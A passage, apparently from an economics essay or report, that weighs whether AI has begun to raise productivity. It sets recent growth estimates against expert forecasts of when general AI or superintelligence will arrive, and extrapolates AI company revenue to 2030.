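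Others think the gains have begun to appear. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that American productivity grew by 2.7 percent in 2025, almost twice its average over the past decade (Fortune, 2026). He saw this as the start of a "harvest phase" after years of investment, but wanted several more periods of strong growth to be sure. In July, his lab's tracker still showed no break in labour productivity. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, blames the delay on companies that use AI to cut costs rather than build new things.

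All these views allow for small effects on output in 2026, so the current figures are little help in judging which is right. The dates when people expect general AI now matter more. A year ago, Dwarkesh Patel argued that models couldn't learn on the job as workers do, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In a debate that Patel introduces in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

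If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales triple every year, they will reach about $400 billion by the end of 2027, or 0.3 percent of today's world product. If Kokotajlo is right about the date, general AI would arrive when AI had barely raised output. At the same pace, sales would pass $10 trillion around the end of 2030. If general AI arrives on Erdil's median date, the economy would then still have about ten years to use partly competent AI.
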